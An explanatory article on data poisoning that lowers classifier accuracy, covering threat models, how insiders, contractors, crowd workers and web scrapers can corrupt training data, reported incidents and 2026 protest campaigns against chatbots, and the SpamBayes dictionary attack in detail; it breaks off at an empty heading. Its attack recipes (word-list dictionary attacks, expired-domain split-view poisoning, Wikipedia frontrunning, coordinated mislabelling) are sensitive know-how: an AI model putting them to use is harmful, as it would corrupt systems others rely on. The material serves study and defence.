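# Data poisoning that lowers classifier accuracy: Naive Bayes, support vector machines and neural networks

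## What accuracy-degrading poisoning is

Accuracy-degrading data poisoning is an attack in which someone tampers with a machine learning model's training data so that it makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. The attacker does not plant a hidden trigger or target a particular victim. For example, a poisoned spam filter discards more legitimate mail, or lets more spam through, for everyone who uses it.

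The attack is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a program that generates signatures of computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. In *The Security of Machine Learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) surveyed the attacks known by then and used their own taxonomy to guide attacks on SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter.

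### Classifiers, accuracy and the poisoning rate

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The lecture slides *Naive bayes document classification* define it as a function γ: X → C, where X is the set of possible documents and C is the set of classes people have chosen for the task, such as spam and non-spam. The training set is a collection of pairs ⟨d, c⟩, where d is a document and c is its class, called its label. A learning algorithm takes the training set and returns γ. This procedure does not check that a label is right or that a document is typical of its class.

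Developers measure the result on a test set, a batch of labelled samples kept out of training. Test accuracy is the share of those samples that the classifier labels correctly. A false positive is a harmless sample that the classifier flags, such as a legitimate email sent to the spam folder, and a false negative is a harmful sample that it misses. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so a small drop can hide a large rise in one of them. For example, if a spam filter is tested on 900 legitimate emails and 100 spam messages, and it flags 27 of the legitimate emails and misses 23 of the spam messages, it makes 50 errors. Its accuracy is 95% and its false positive rate is 27/900, or 3%. If it flags 90 legitimate emails and misses 10 spam messages after poisoning, its accuracy falls by only five points, to 90%, but it now flags one legitimate email in ten, and most users would probably turn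 it off.

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean samples they join. Many papers divide by the whole mixed set instead. Three poisoned samples added to 100 clean ones make a rate of 3%, but they are 3/103, or 2.9%, of the mixed set. A rate of r per clean sample is a share of r/(1 + r) of the whole, so the difference is trivial for small attacks and grows with large ones. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, classifies attacks as small if they poison up to 10% of the training set and medium if they poison up to 30%. If the attacker adds the poison to clean data, those limits correspond to about 11 and 43 poisoned samples per 100 clean ones. An attacker who relabels existing samples adds nothing to the total, so three wrong labels in a set of 100 are 3% of the whole and 3/97, or 3.1%, of the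 clean remainder.

### How three kinds of classifier learn

A Naive Bayes filter learns by counting. For each class c it estimates p(c), the share of training messages that belong to the class, and p(w | c), the share of the words in that class that are the word w. To classify a new message, it multiplies p(c) by p(w | c) for every word in the message and picks the class with the highest product. The method is "naive" because the multiplication treats words as independent of one another within a class, which they are not. The filter classifies using only these counts, and every training message changes them. Suppose the training spam and the legitimate mail each contain 10,000 words, and "meeting" appears 10 times in the spam and 100 times in the legitimate mail. The word is ten times as common in legitimate mail, so it is evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker then gets another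 1,000 words of spam into the training set, 190 of them "meeting". The word's share of spam rises to 200 in 11,000, or 1.8%, against 1% in legitimate mail, so it becomes evidence that a message is spam. All the labels are still correct, since the attacker's messages really are spam.

A support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary. It treats each sample as a list of numbers x with a label y of +1 or −1, and it classifies by the sign of w·x + b, where w and b are the values it has to learn. The points where w·x + b equals zero form the boundary: a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more. If several boundaries would separate the classes, the SVM takes the one with the widest margin, meaning the widest empty strip around it. The strip's width is 2/‖w‖. Real classes usually overlap, so the standard version minimises

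½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

The first term favours a wide margin. The second, called the hinge loss, penalises every sample that lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and the constant C sets the weight of that penalty. Samples on the correct side and outside the margin add no penalty, and removing one doesn't move the boundary, so the boundary depends only on the samples near it or across it, the support vectors. A poisoned sample deep among others of its own label therefore has no effect, but one deep in the opposite class adds a large penalty. Because this penalty grows with distance without limit, the algorithm tilts the boundary to reduce it. Cinà and colleagues illustrate this with a street-sign classifier, in which the poisoned samples rotate the boundary until stop signs fall on the speed-limit side.

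A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and learning means adjusting the weights, which can number in the millions or far more. A loss function ℓ measures how badly the output misses the label. Training starts from random weights θ, takes a small batch of B samples, and moves the weights a short step η in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

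θ ← θ − η · (1/B) Σ ∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

This is gradient descent, and the loop repeats many thousands of times. Each sample pushes the weights towards values that make its own label more likely, and the step is the average of these pushes. At 3 poisoned samples per 100 clean ones, the poison supplies about 3% of the pushes, but often more than 3% of their combined strength, because samples that the network gets wrong tend to have larger gradients. The clean samples counteract the poison, and a large network may also be able to fit a few wrong labels without changing its answers elsewhere. The attacker also has trouble predicting the outcome, because the final weights depend on the random start and the order of the batches. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), which analyses attacks on training step by step, removes part of that uncertainty by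 assuming that the batch order stays the same before and after poisoning.

### Three attacks that are easily confused with it

Access to training data also allows an attacker to plant a backdoor. In the street-sign example, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a small sticker on them and labels them as speed limits. The trained model classifies clean stop signs correctly but misreads any that carry the sticker. BadNets, the 2017 attack that introduced the method, used small patches of this kind on images. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that backdoored models can behave normally on clean inputs and still misclassify triggered ones with high reliability. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a backdoor requires control of both the training data and the inputs to the deployed model, since someone has to add the trigger to those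 inputs. Accuracy-degrading poisoning requires control of only the training data, because the model fails on inputs that ordinary users supply.

Targeted poisoning aims at one chosen input or a handful of them, such as a program that the attacker wants a malware detector to pass as safe. The model otherwise behaves much the same, and a test set is unlikely to contain the chosen input. Some attacks fall between targeted poisoning and general damage. Vassilev and colleagues describe subpopulation attacks, which poison a model against every sample that shares certain features. If the group is small, average accuracy barely changes, even though the model has become less accurate for the people in that group.

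Evasion happens after training and does not change the model. For example, a spammer who misspells telltale words to get past a filter has to disguise each new message. Poisoning, by contrast, corrupts the model itself, so its effects can last (*SAGE*, 2026). In practice, they persist until someone retrains the model on cleaner data.

Cinà and colleagues distinguish which inputs an attack affects from which wrong answer the attacker wants, two questions that the word "indiscriminate" tends to merge. Poisoning that makes a classifier label stop signs in general as speed limit signs is indiscriminate about the input but specific about the error. It still counts as accuracy-degrading because any clean stop sign may be misclassified.

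### The NIST vocabulary

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by what they violate. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a system, an integrity violation makes the system produce the predictions the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the data or the model. Accuracy-degrading poisoning falls under availability as "availability poisoning" (NISTAML.013), while targeted poisoning, backdoors and evasion are integrity violations. A poisoned classifier still answers every query, but it is of little use if nobody trusts its answers. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the early attacks degraded the entire model to prevent its use.

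Besides loss of accuracy, the category includes energy-latency attacks, which make a model run slower and use more energy, and model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also includes damage to calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* calls the same attack "indiscriminate", and *SAGE* calls it "untargeted".

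These terms come from the March 2025 edition. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on November 9, 2026, with comments open until December 18. The draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems, AI that takes actions as well as making predictions.

### What the attacker can do and know

An attacker with some control over training data may be able to add samples, relabel them, alter their features or delete them, but not every attacker can do all four. Anyone who can send email can add a message to a spam filter's future training data, but changing the label on a stored message requires access to the labelling process or the database. Label-flip attacks change only the labels, making them wrong, while clean-label attacks change only the features, so the labels still look correct. In clean-label attacks the attacker can't choose the labels, a restriction NIST calls a "label limit". NIST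 gives malware detection as a realistic case, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but anti-virus signatures or other outside methods assign the labels.

*Exact Certification* sets limits on these powers, with ε bounding how far the attacker may change features and ν bounding the changes to labels. Setting ν to zero leaves only clean-label attacks, and setting ε to zero leaves only label flips. A more powerful attacker may replace up to n training samples with arbitrary points. Replacement combines deletion and addition, whereas NIST's definition of training data control mentions only inserting and modifying samples. Deletion alone deserves more attention than that, because removing every night-time photograph from a set of street-sign images adds no suspicious samples but will probably make the model less accurate after dark.

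The attacker's knowledge matters as much. Cinà and colleagues divide it into knowledge of the clean training data, the model (including its learned weights, settings and training algorithm) and the test inputs. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the system. Few outsiders know this much, though an insider might, and researchers study this setting mainly because it gives the worst case for judging a defence. In a black-box setting, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box settings cover the wide range in between, such as when the attacker knows the type of model but not its weights, or has data of the same kind as the victim's.

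An attacker who lacks the victim's model can collect similar data, train a substitute model and design poison against it, hoping the poison also works on the victim's model. Vassilev and colleagues discuss this common transfer method under gray-box attacks, while Cinà and colleagues list it as black-box but concede that it assumes partial knowledge of the data or the model. Two papers can therefore report "black-box" results for attackers of quite different strength, so the stated assumptions are more informative than the name. Label flipping needs the least knowledge of all, since a wrong label is wrong for any model, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may take a large percentage of poisoned samples.

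### The attacker's dilemma

Backdoors and targeted attacks leave a model's overall accuracy mostly intact, which helps them stay hidden. Poisoning meant to lower accuracy is harder to hide because ordinary tests measure accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues write that these availability attacks are usually detectable through standard performance metrics because the degradation is large. Cinà and colleagues consider the attack infeasible in outsourced training, where a client hands its data to an outside firm and gets a finished model back, because a model with reduced accuracy would fail the client's validation. A malicious trainer would have to do some other kind of harm, and they give the example of "sponge" poisoning, which makes the model slower to respond.

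That argument is strong where the client has a clean test set and knows what accuracy to expect, but weaker where either is missing. The developer of a first model has no earlier score to compare with and may attribute an accuracy of 88% to a hard problem. On a test set of 1,000 samples, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a one-point drop is weak evidence of poisoning. The test set may also come from the same contaminated pool as the training data. If the attacker has added 3 mislabelled samples per 100 clean ones to that pool, a perfect classifier would score only about 97% on a random sample of it, and a model that had learned some of the wrong labels could be marked correct for repeating them.

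Detecting a drop in accuracy does not undo the attack. A low score does not show which samples caused it, and an accidental labelling error or a bug in the code could produce the same score. The developer may have to delay the release or go back to an older model while looking for the cause, and an attacker who only wanted the classifier out of service may then have succeeded.

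## How insiders, contractors and outsiders get bad samples into training data

Building a classifier takes several steps, and different people can tamper with the data at each one. In the street-sign example, a car's camera photographs a stop sign, or a program copies a photograph of one from a website. An annotator labels the photograph "stop". A data engineer stores it with a few hundred thousand others, and a script crops and resizes them all. The learning algorithm then processes them in batches, and someone tests the finished model on other samples.

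| Step | Who can usually reach the data | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Users, website owners, data sellers, collection staff | Which samples enter, their features and sometimes their labels |
| Labelling | Staff annotators, labelling firms, crowd workers | Labels |
| Storage | Data engineers, administrators, intruders with stolen passwords | Everything, including which samples remain |
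| Preparation | Engineers who write the cleaning and resizing scripts | Features or labels of every sample at once |
| Training | Machine learning engineers, interns, outside trainers | Which samples the model sees, the training code and the weights |
| Testing | Whoever chooses and labels the test set | The measured accuracy |

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report from the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, considers collection the most exposed step, because developers with limited resources take their data from the internet or from suppliers they can't check. But someone who tampers at collection still has to get past any later checks, while someone who changes the data just before training may face none. Hershkovitz notes that preparing the data, by normalising samples and removing duplicates, may remove superficial irregularities that would have exposed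 a fake. For example, a resizing script often discards a photograph's metadata, which may name the editing program used to forge it.

### Insiders

An annotator can mislabel only the samples in their own queue. If 20 annotators share the work equally, one who mislabels everything corrupts 5% of the set, and a spot check would soon catch them. One who mislabels a tenth of their samples corrupts only 0.5%, but the errors look like carelessness.

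A data engineer with write access to the stored set has no such limit. If the labels are in a database, a single command can change "stop" to "speed limit" on 6,000 images. The engineer can also add, alter or delete samples. Deletion is especially hard to trace because it leaves a smaller set but no bad sample to find. An administrator, who manages the machines and accounts, may have the same access and may also be able to edit the logs of who changed what. An administrator could also undo months of label corrections by restoring an old backup, which could pass for an honest mistake.

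Engineers who write the preparation scripts can poison training data without changing the stored copy. Most training code refers to classes by number, so a script that swaps classes 14 and 15 as it loads the labels would mislabel every sample of both. Anyone who audited the stored data would find the labels correct. Hershkovitz warns that an intruder who controls the preparation scripts or the storage system could also insert poisoned samples late enough to survive the validation checks.

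Insiders also know more than most attackers. They may know the model type, the contents of the test set and the company's checks, which brings them close to the white-box setting. Hershkovitz distinguishes aggrieved insiders, who tend to cause conspicuous errors or outright destruction, from insiders recruited by a state, a rival or a criminal group to plant subtle, lasting faults. Poisoning that lowers accuracy seems to suit aggrieved insiders better, since recruited ones would usually want the model to stay in use.

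In the best-known recent accusation of insider sabotage, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, alleges that an intern disrupted training jobs by writing and changing code. It does not allege that he altered training samples or labels. ByteDance confirmed that it had fired someone who "maliciously interfered" with model training tasks (Fortune, 2024). The allegations of code manipulation and unauthorised modifications appear in an internal memo, which Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) cites by way of a Chinese legal newspaper. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance dated the tampering to June and July 2024, dismissed the intern in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

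The South China Morning Post reported that posts on Chinese social media claimed the sabotage had hit more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those claims exaggerated. It acknowledged a significant waste of resources on one research project but said its official projects and other business were unaffected. The intern denied wrongdoing and blamed another intern, according to Marketing-Interactive. Even if every allegation is true, the case is evidence about access and motive, not about poisoned data. ByteDance says he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, which fits Hershkovitz's description of an insider with a grievance. Someone who can interfere with training jobs for weeks can often reach the training data too, and the jobs would still have run with wrong labels.

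Hershkovitz adds AI agents to the list of insiders. A company may give an agent continuous access to internal data to collect and sort training samples. An attacker who takes control of the agent could filter or alter those samples without having their own account. Hershkovitz bases this on a security company's predictions for 2026, not on a known attack.

### Bought data and outsourced labelling

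A company that buys a dataset receives finished samples and labels but usually can't see how the seller gathered them. Hershkovitz warns that a compromised data broker, or a service that generates synthetic data, could pass the same faulty set to many customers. The buyer still controls training and can test the model on data from another source. If the buyer instead tests on part of the purchased data, it will measure accuracy against the seller's labels, even if those labels are wrong. This route remains a warning for now, because none of the four cases that Hershkovitz examines in detail involves a bought dataset.

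In outsourced labelling, a customer sends its samples to a contractor, which returns labels. The contractor can only flip labels, not add samples or alter their features, but it sees every sample the customer sends and can choose which ones to mislabel. It often also labels the test set. Suppose yield signs make up 4% of the images, and the contractor labels them all "no entry" in both the training set and the test set. The classifier learns to call yield signs "no entry", and these errors count as correct because the test labels are wrong too. If measured accuracy is 95% in every class, true accuracy is about 91%.

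Anyone who looked through the yield signs would notice something wrong. A more careful contractor would mislabel only distant or blurred signs, which an honest annotator might also get wrong. Hershkovitz mentions that annotators and contractors could also target metadata. For example, a false date or location could cause the customer to put a correctly labeled sample in the wrong part of the dataset.

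### Outsourced training

Cinà and colleagues rule out accuracy-degrading attacks on outsourced training because the customer's validation would detect them, so their survey covers only backdoor attacks in this setting. They assume that the customer has little computing power and receives either a trained model or access to one as an online service. The trainer controls the whole procedure, and the customer never learns which data the trainer actually used.

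A customer with no labelled data of its own, however, may have to rely on the trainer's test results or on a test set from the same firm. The trainer can then leave out the inputs on which the model fails. Cinà and colleagues describe a customer that does its own validation, but a company that lacks the means to train a model may well lack the means to test one.

Even a customer with clean test data may not know what score to expect. Suppose the contract requires 90% accuracy and honest training would have reached 96%. A trainer who delivers 91% has met the contract, even though the model is five points less accurate than it should be. To discover the loss, the customer would need to train a second model on the same data, which is the work it hired the trainer to do. Hershkovitz observes that defenders typically lack such a known clean baseline.

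Damage to a rare class can also pass the test. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 images in a validation set show a level-crossing sign. An unpoisoned model gets 18 of those right and scores 95% overall. The delivered model gets only 8 right but does equally well on the other images, so it scores 94.5%. That half-point drop is about one standard error for a test of this size, so it would give the customer no reason to suspect that the model misses most level-crossing signs. Hershkovitz makes the same point about subpopulation attacks, using the example of a model that flags online radicalisation. The model works normally on most people's posts but wrongly marks those of one minority as high-risk.

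Validation therefore limits the damage to what the customer's test would miss, which may be a few points of overall accuracy or most of the accuracy on a rare class. A malicious trainer may not need poisoned samples to do that much damage, since it could stop training early or edit the weights. The argument also doesn't apply to a company that buys data or labels and trains the model itself, since it has no outside trainer to return a bad model to.

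### User feedback

Many services retrain their classifiers on user reports, so a "not spam" button lets outsiders supply labels. A spammer can write a message, send it to accounts they control, and report it as legitimate from those accounts, which gives them control of both the features and the label.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, a first-hand account from Google's side, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw off Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as not spam. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein calls the method model skewing, because it aims to shift the boundary between good and bad mail in the attacker's favour. If it works, the filter produces more false negatives and may let through other people's spam along with the attacker's.

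The poisoning rate in such an attack depends on the number of reports, which can be far smaller than the number of emails. If honest users of a mail service send in 100,000 reports a day, an attacker who reports ten messages a day from each of 1,000 accounts adds 10,000 false reports. That is 10% of the honest total, even if the service handles a billion messages.

Bursztein's account is strong evidence that the attempts happened, but it does not show that they succeeded. He gives no figures for extra spam delivered or lost accuracy. He also says that Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system and other tools, so an attacker who skewed one of them might not have changed what reached the inbox.

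Feedback can also cause false positives. Attackers report legitimate content as abusive to hurt a competitor or take revenge. Bursztein reproduces a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. In his most prominent example, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking in app stores. Bursztein does not say that anyone trained a classifier on those ratings.

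### Crowdsourced labels

Crowdsourcing platforms split labelling into small paid tasks that almost anyone can take. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. Insincere answers there rose by more than 200% between 2018 and 2020. Most of the workers who gave bad answers were probably careless or rushed rather than malicious. Customers allow for carelessness by giving each sample to several workers and taking the majority label, which works well if their mistakes are independent.

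Coordinated workers can defeat majority voting, especially if they can choose their tasks. Suppose three workers label each sample, 5% of workers are malicious and always agree on the same wrong answer, and the honest ones make no mistakes. If the platform assigns tasks at random, two or more malicious workers label the same sample only about 0.7% of the time, so voting removes most of the damage. If they can pick their own samples, they can work in pairs. Their 5% share of the labels amounts to 15 labels per 100 samples, enough to outvote the honest worker on 7 or 8 of them. About 7.5% of the final labels are then wrong, which is more than the malicious workers' share of the labeling.

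Hershkovitz suggests that 3% to 5% of annotators, acting together, could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The arithmetic makes this plausible where workers choose their tasks, but much less so where they don't. The Mechanical Turk figures can't confirm or refute the claim because they cover unreliable workers, not organised ones. Hershkovitz also notes that members of an organised group can each look reliable by mixing correct labels with wrong ones.

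### Web scraping

Web scraping is the automatic collection of pages or images. Outsiders can poison scraped data by publishing bad samples online and waiting for a scraper to collect them. They often control the label too, because many scrapers take it from the caption or the text near the image. Cinà and colleagues mention a group of extremists who poisoned Google's image search by submitting pictures of portable ovens on wheels with the tag "Jewish baby strollers".

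Attackers can also poison a dataset that has already been compiled. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the images separately. Some of these addresses are on domains that have expired. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys such a domain and puts a different image at the old address. The list is the same as when its makers checked it, but anyone who now downloads the images receives the attacker's. Hershkovitz reports an estimate by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset this way would cost about $60.

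Wikipedia is vulnerable to a different attack, called frontrunning. Many developers train on periodic copies of the site, which its operators make on a predictable schedule. An attacker who edits an article just before the copying starts may get false text into the copy, even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later. The same researchers estimated that an attacker could poison at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents this way.

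Both figures describe what an attacker could do, not an actual attack. The $60 estimate is more worrying for targeted attacks and backdoors than for overall accuracy, because it covers a poisoning rate of only 0.01%. That is one poisoned sample per 10,000 clean ones, far below the rates that most accuracy-degrading attacks use. At the same price per image, poisoning 1% would cost $6,000, and the attacker would have to find a hundred times as many images on domains that were for sale.

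### The 2026 campaigns

In 2026, public campaigns began urging people to poison AI training data as a protest. They mostly target chatbots rather than classifiers, but many share the goal of making the models less useful overall. The organisers of one project, Poison Fountain, which started in January, want AI companies' web crawlers to pick up corrupted training data. Futurism reported that, according to one source, the project's members work for major US AI companies. It also said the project could in theory do serious damage if it reached a large enough scale.

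A Reddit group called r/poisonai also began in January and had 46,000 followers by August, when AdNews covered it in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success is a hoax, spread through posts, that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. The search engine DuckDuckGo repeated this in its AI summaries for a time.

That was probably not training-data poisoning. AI search tools usually look up web pages when a user asks a question and summarise what they find, so a false page can change the answer without changing the model. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a technology journalist who published a made-up article naming himself the best hot-dog eater in his profession. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Although the post's title calls this poisoning training data, 24 hours is too short for a company to have collected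 the page, trained a new model on it and released the result. The DuckDuckGo summary also appears to have been fixed since, which is much easier when the false claim is in a search result than when a model has learned it.

A planted page affects answers to questions on its subject and stops working when the search tool drops it. To make a trained model worse at everything, the campaigners would have to get a lot of bad material past the AI companies' filters, and the companies can easily exclude a group that posts openly under one name. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that poisoning attacks were "pretty effective" at influencing how an AI understands a situation. He also said that AI companies will tolerate some poisoning because they still gain grammar, vocabulary and jargon from the same posts. Reddit has left the group alone because it considers the content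 clearly satire.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial chatbots are hard to poison, but that systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies are more exposed because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. The poisoning rate supports this, since a thousand bad samples equal 0.0001% of a billion clean ones but 10% of 10,000. However, a hospital's classifier usually learns from the hospital's own records, which Reddit users can't edit. Neither AdNews nor TechRadar reports a measured fall in any trained model's accuracy.

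### Attempts and measured harm

Hershkovitz describes data poisoning as an operational threat rather than a theoretical one, citing four "real-world" cases. One is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter. In March 2016, users fed it racist and inflammatory messages, and Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours of launch. The attack succeeded in making the chatbot offensive, but it did not measurably increase a classifier's errors.

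Another case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Investigators documented in detail more than 1,900 links to it across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, as well as the changes to articles. The effect on AI models is less certain because, as with the rabies hoax, a chatbot that repeats a Pravda story may have learned it in training or found it in a search.

The other two cases are research demonstrations. One is the work on expired domains and Wikipedia copies. In the other, researchers poisoned a model that predicts a quantity rather than a class, the dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The recommended dose changed by an average of 93% for three-quarters of patients.

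The Gmail attempts are the clearest case here of attacks meant to lower the accuracy of a classifier in everyday use. To measure their effect, Google would have had to train the same filter with and without the false reports and compare the two on the same mail. Bursztein recommends a similar comparison between each new classifier and the previous one, but he gives no results from late 2017.

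## Poisoning Naive Bayes by corrupting word counts

Outsiders can't retrain Gmail's filter to measure the effect of the false reports, but they can poison a small open-source filter and count its errors. Researchers have run such tests since 2004, mostly on Naive Bayes filters.

### Early tests, 2004 to 2006

At a spam conference at MIT in 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, a free spam filter. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) recalls that adding random words to a short spam message got only 0.04% of the altered messages through. In the second attack, which worked, he sent one user 10,000 spam emails, each with random words and a hidden remote image that let the sender detect whether the message had arrived. He used the results to train a second filter and found a small set of words that could get spam past the first. Graham-Cumming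 called both methods poisoning, but under the NIST definitions they are evasion.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd of Dalhousie University tested actual poisoning the same year by adding common English words to the spam they used for training and testing. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming concluded from their data that the filter had become too likely to classify messages as spam.

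Graham-Cumming's own 2006 experiment aimed for the opposite error, making a filter miss spam. He fed the filter emails whose body was a single made-up word, such as HLAHEJGE. The filter recognised them as spam from their headers and automatically trained on them. Each one added to the spam total but contained none of the usual spam words, so those words made up a smaller share of it. The filter's detection rate fell from 99.8% to just under 97%, but this took 341,700 extra emails, a hundred for every real spam message in the test. Graham-Cumming judged the attack impractical.

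### How SpamBayes scores an email

Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley found an attack that required far less effort. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, they chose SpamBayes because it relied purely on machine learning and people had downloaded it more than 700,000 times.

SpamBayes splits each email into words and similar pieces of text, including parts of the header and of web addresses. It records whether a word appears in an email, not how often. Let S and L be the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and S(w) and L(w) the numbers of each that contain the word w. The raw spam score of the word is

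P(w) = [S(w)/S] / [S(w)/S + L(w)/L].

A score of 0 means the word has appeared only in legitimate mail, and 1 means only in spam. A word that has appeared once, in a spam email, would therefore score 1 on very thin evidence. SpamBayes corrects for this by pulling the scores of rare words towards 0.5. If N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, the smoothed score under the default settings is

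f(w) = [0.5 + N(w)·P(w)] / [1 + N(w)].

The word seen once now scores 0.75. After a hundred appearances, smoothing hardly matters.

To classify a new email, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores using Fisher's method, a statistical test that pools many separate pieces of evidence:

A = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f(w))

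B = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + A − B)/2.

Here F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and n is the number of words used. If the words look like spam, A is close to 1 and B is close to 0, so the message score I is close to 1. If they look legitimate, I is close to 0. If there is strong evidence for both, A and B are both small and I is close to 0.5. By default, SpamBayes labels an email legitimate if I is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

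Textbook Naive Bayes always picks the more likely class, whereas SpamBayes can also label a message "unsure". Textbook Naive Bayes also accounts for how common spam is overall, while SpamBayes scores each word as if half of all mail were spam. Some textbook versions record only whether words are present, as SpamBayes does, but they also treat a missing word as evidence, which SpamBayes ignores. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tried to derive SpamBayes's whole procedure from a single probability model and could not. SpamBayes does share the "naive" assumption that words are independent, which matters most to an attacker. BogoFilter, Thunderbird's spam filter and the learning part of SpamAssassin use the same algorithm as SpamBayes.

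### The dictionary attack

A dictionary attack corrupts the counts of tens of thousands of words at once, instead of just one as in the "meeting" example. The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words, the victim's filter trains on them as spam, and legitimate emails that use those words later look like spam to the filter. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can write any message body but can't choose the header, and that every attack email enters the training set correctly labelled as spam.

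The attacker needs to know almost nothing about the victim's mail. Adding one word to an attack email doesn't change the score of any other word, and a higher word score generally raises the message score. The best attack email would therefore contain every word, name and misspelling that the victim might receive. No one could send such an email, but the researchers simulated its effect and called it the optimal attack. They compared it with attacks using two more realistic word lists: the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary, and the 90,000 most common words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Nelson later added a shorter list of the 25,000 most common Usenet words.

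The emails came from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 52,790 spam and 39,399 legitimate emails based on mail from the energy company Enron. In the main experiment, the researchers drew 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and added enough attack emails to make up 0.1% to 10% of the mixed set. Barreno and colleagues ran the same attacks on smaller inboxes of about 1,000 emails and counted "spam" and "unsure" labels separately. The table shows the effect on legitimate mail when attack emails made up 1% of the training set.

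| Word list | Labelled spam (1,000 emails) | Labelled unsure (1,000 emails) | Misclassified overall (10,000 emails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 2.5% | not given |
| Aspell dictionary | 12% | 23% | 18% |
| Usenet, 25,000 words | not tested | not tested | 19% |
| Usenet, 90,000 words | 24% | 29% | 37% |
| Optimal (simulated) | 83% | 12% | 96% |

The 2008 paper gives 36% instead of 37% for the longer Usenet list. For the other poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10%, it plots curves but gives no numbers. The optimal attack quickly makes the filter label all legitimate mail as spam, and all the attacks do serious damage by a poisoning rate of 1%, which is 101 attack emails. The Usenet lists work better for their size than the Aspell dictionary because they include slang and common misspellings. The shorter list has barely a quarter as many words as Aspell but does slightly more damage.

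The two realistic attacks that Barreno and colleagues repeated did more damage in the small inboxes, even at the same poisoning rate. Words that the filter has never seen may explain this. SpamBayes ignores such a word before the attack because it scores 0.5, but the score rises to 0.95 after only ten attack emails that contain it. A filter trained on 1,000 emails has seen fewer words than one trained on 10,000, so the attack can raise the scores of more words in a new email this way.

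The attack helps the spammer only when users get tired of searching the spam folder for real messages and turn the filter off. In the small inboxes, the longer Usenet attack raised the share of spam that SpamBayes labelled as spam from 80% to 99%. But if "unsure" counts as an error, accuracy on an even mix of spam and legitimate mail fell from about 89% to 73%, and the whole drop came from errors on legitimate mail.

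### Why rare words are the weak point

Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails. A fairly rare word appears in 20 of the legitimate emails and 2 of the spam emails. Without smoothing, its score is 2/22, or 0.09. The attacker then adds 101 emails that all contain the word. It now appears in 103 of 5,101 spam emails, or 2.02%, against 0.4% of legitimate emails, and its score is

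2.02 / (2.02 + 0.4) = 0.83.

A word that appears in 500 legitimate and 50 spam emails also starts at 0.09. After the attack, it appears in 151 of 5,101 spam emails, or 2.96%, and still in 10% of legitimate emails, so its score rises only to 0.23. The attack adds about two percentage points to each word's share of spam emails, which is five times the rare word's share of legitimate emails but a fifth of the common word's.

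If all ten scored words in an email are like the rare one, the attack raises its message score from near 0 to 0.99, and SpamBayes labels it spam. If the email also contains ten words like the common one, it scores roughly 0.7 and SpamBayes labels it "unsure". Smoothing offers little protection, since it would only change the rare word's starting score from 0.09 to 0.11. Nelson points out that rare words are the easiest to corrupt, but each is unlikely to appear in a given future email. The attack therefore needs a long list of words.

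### How much text the attack needs

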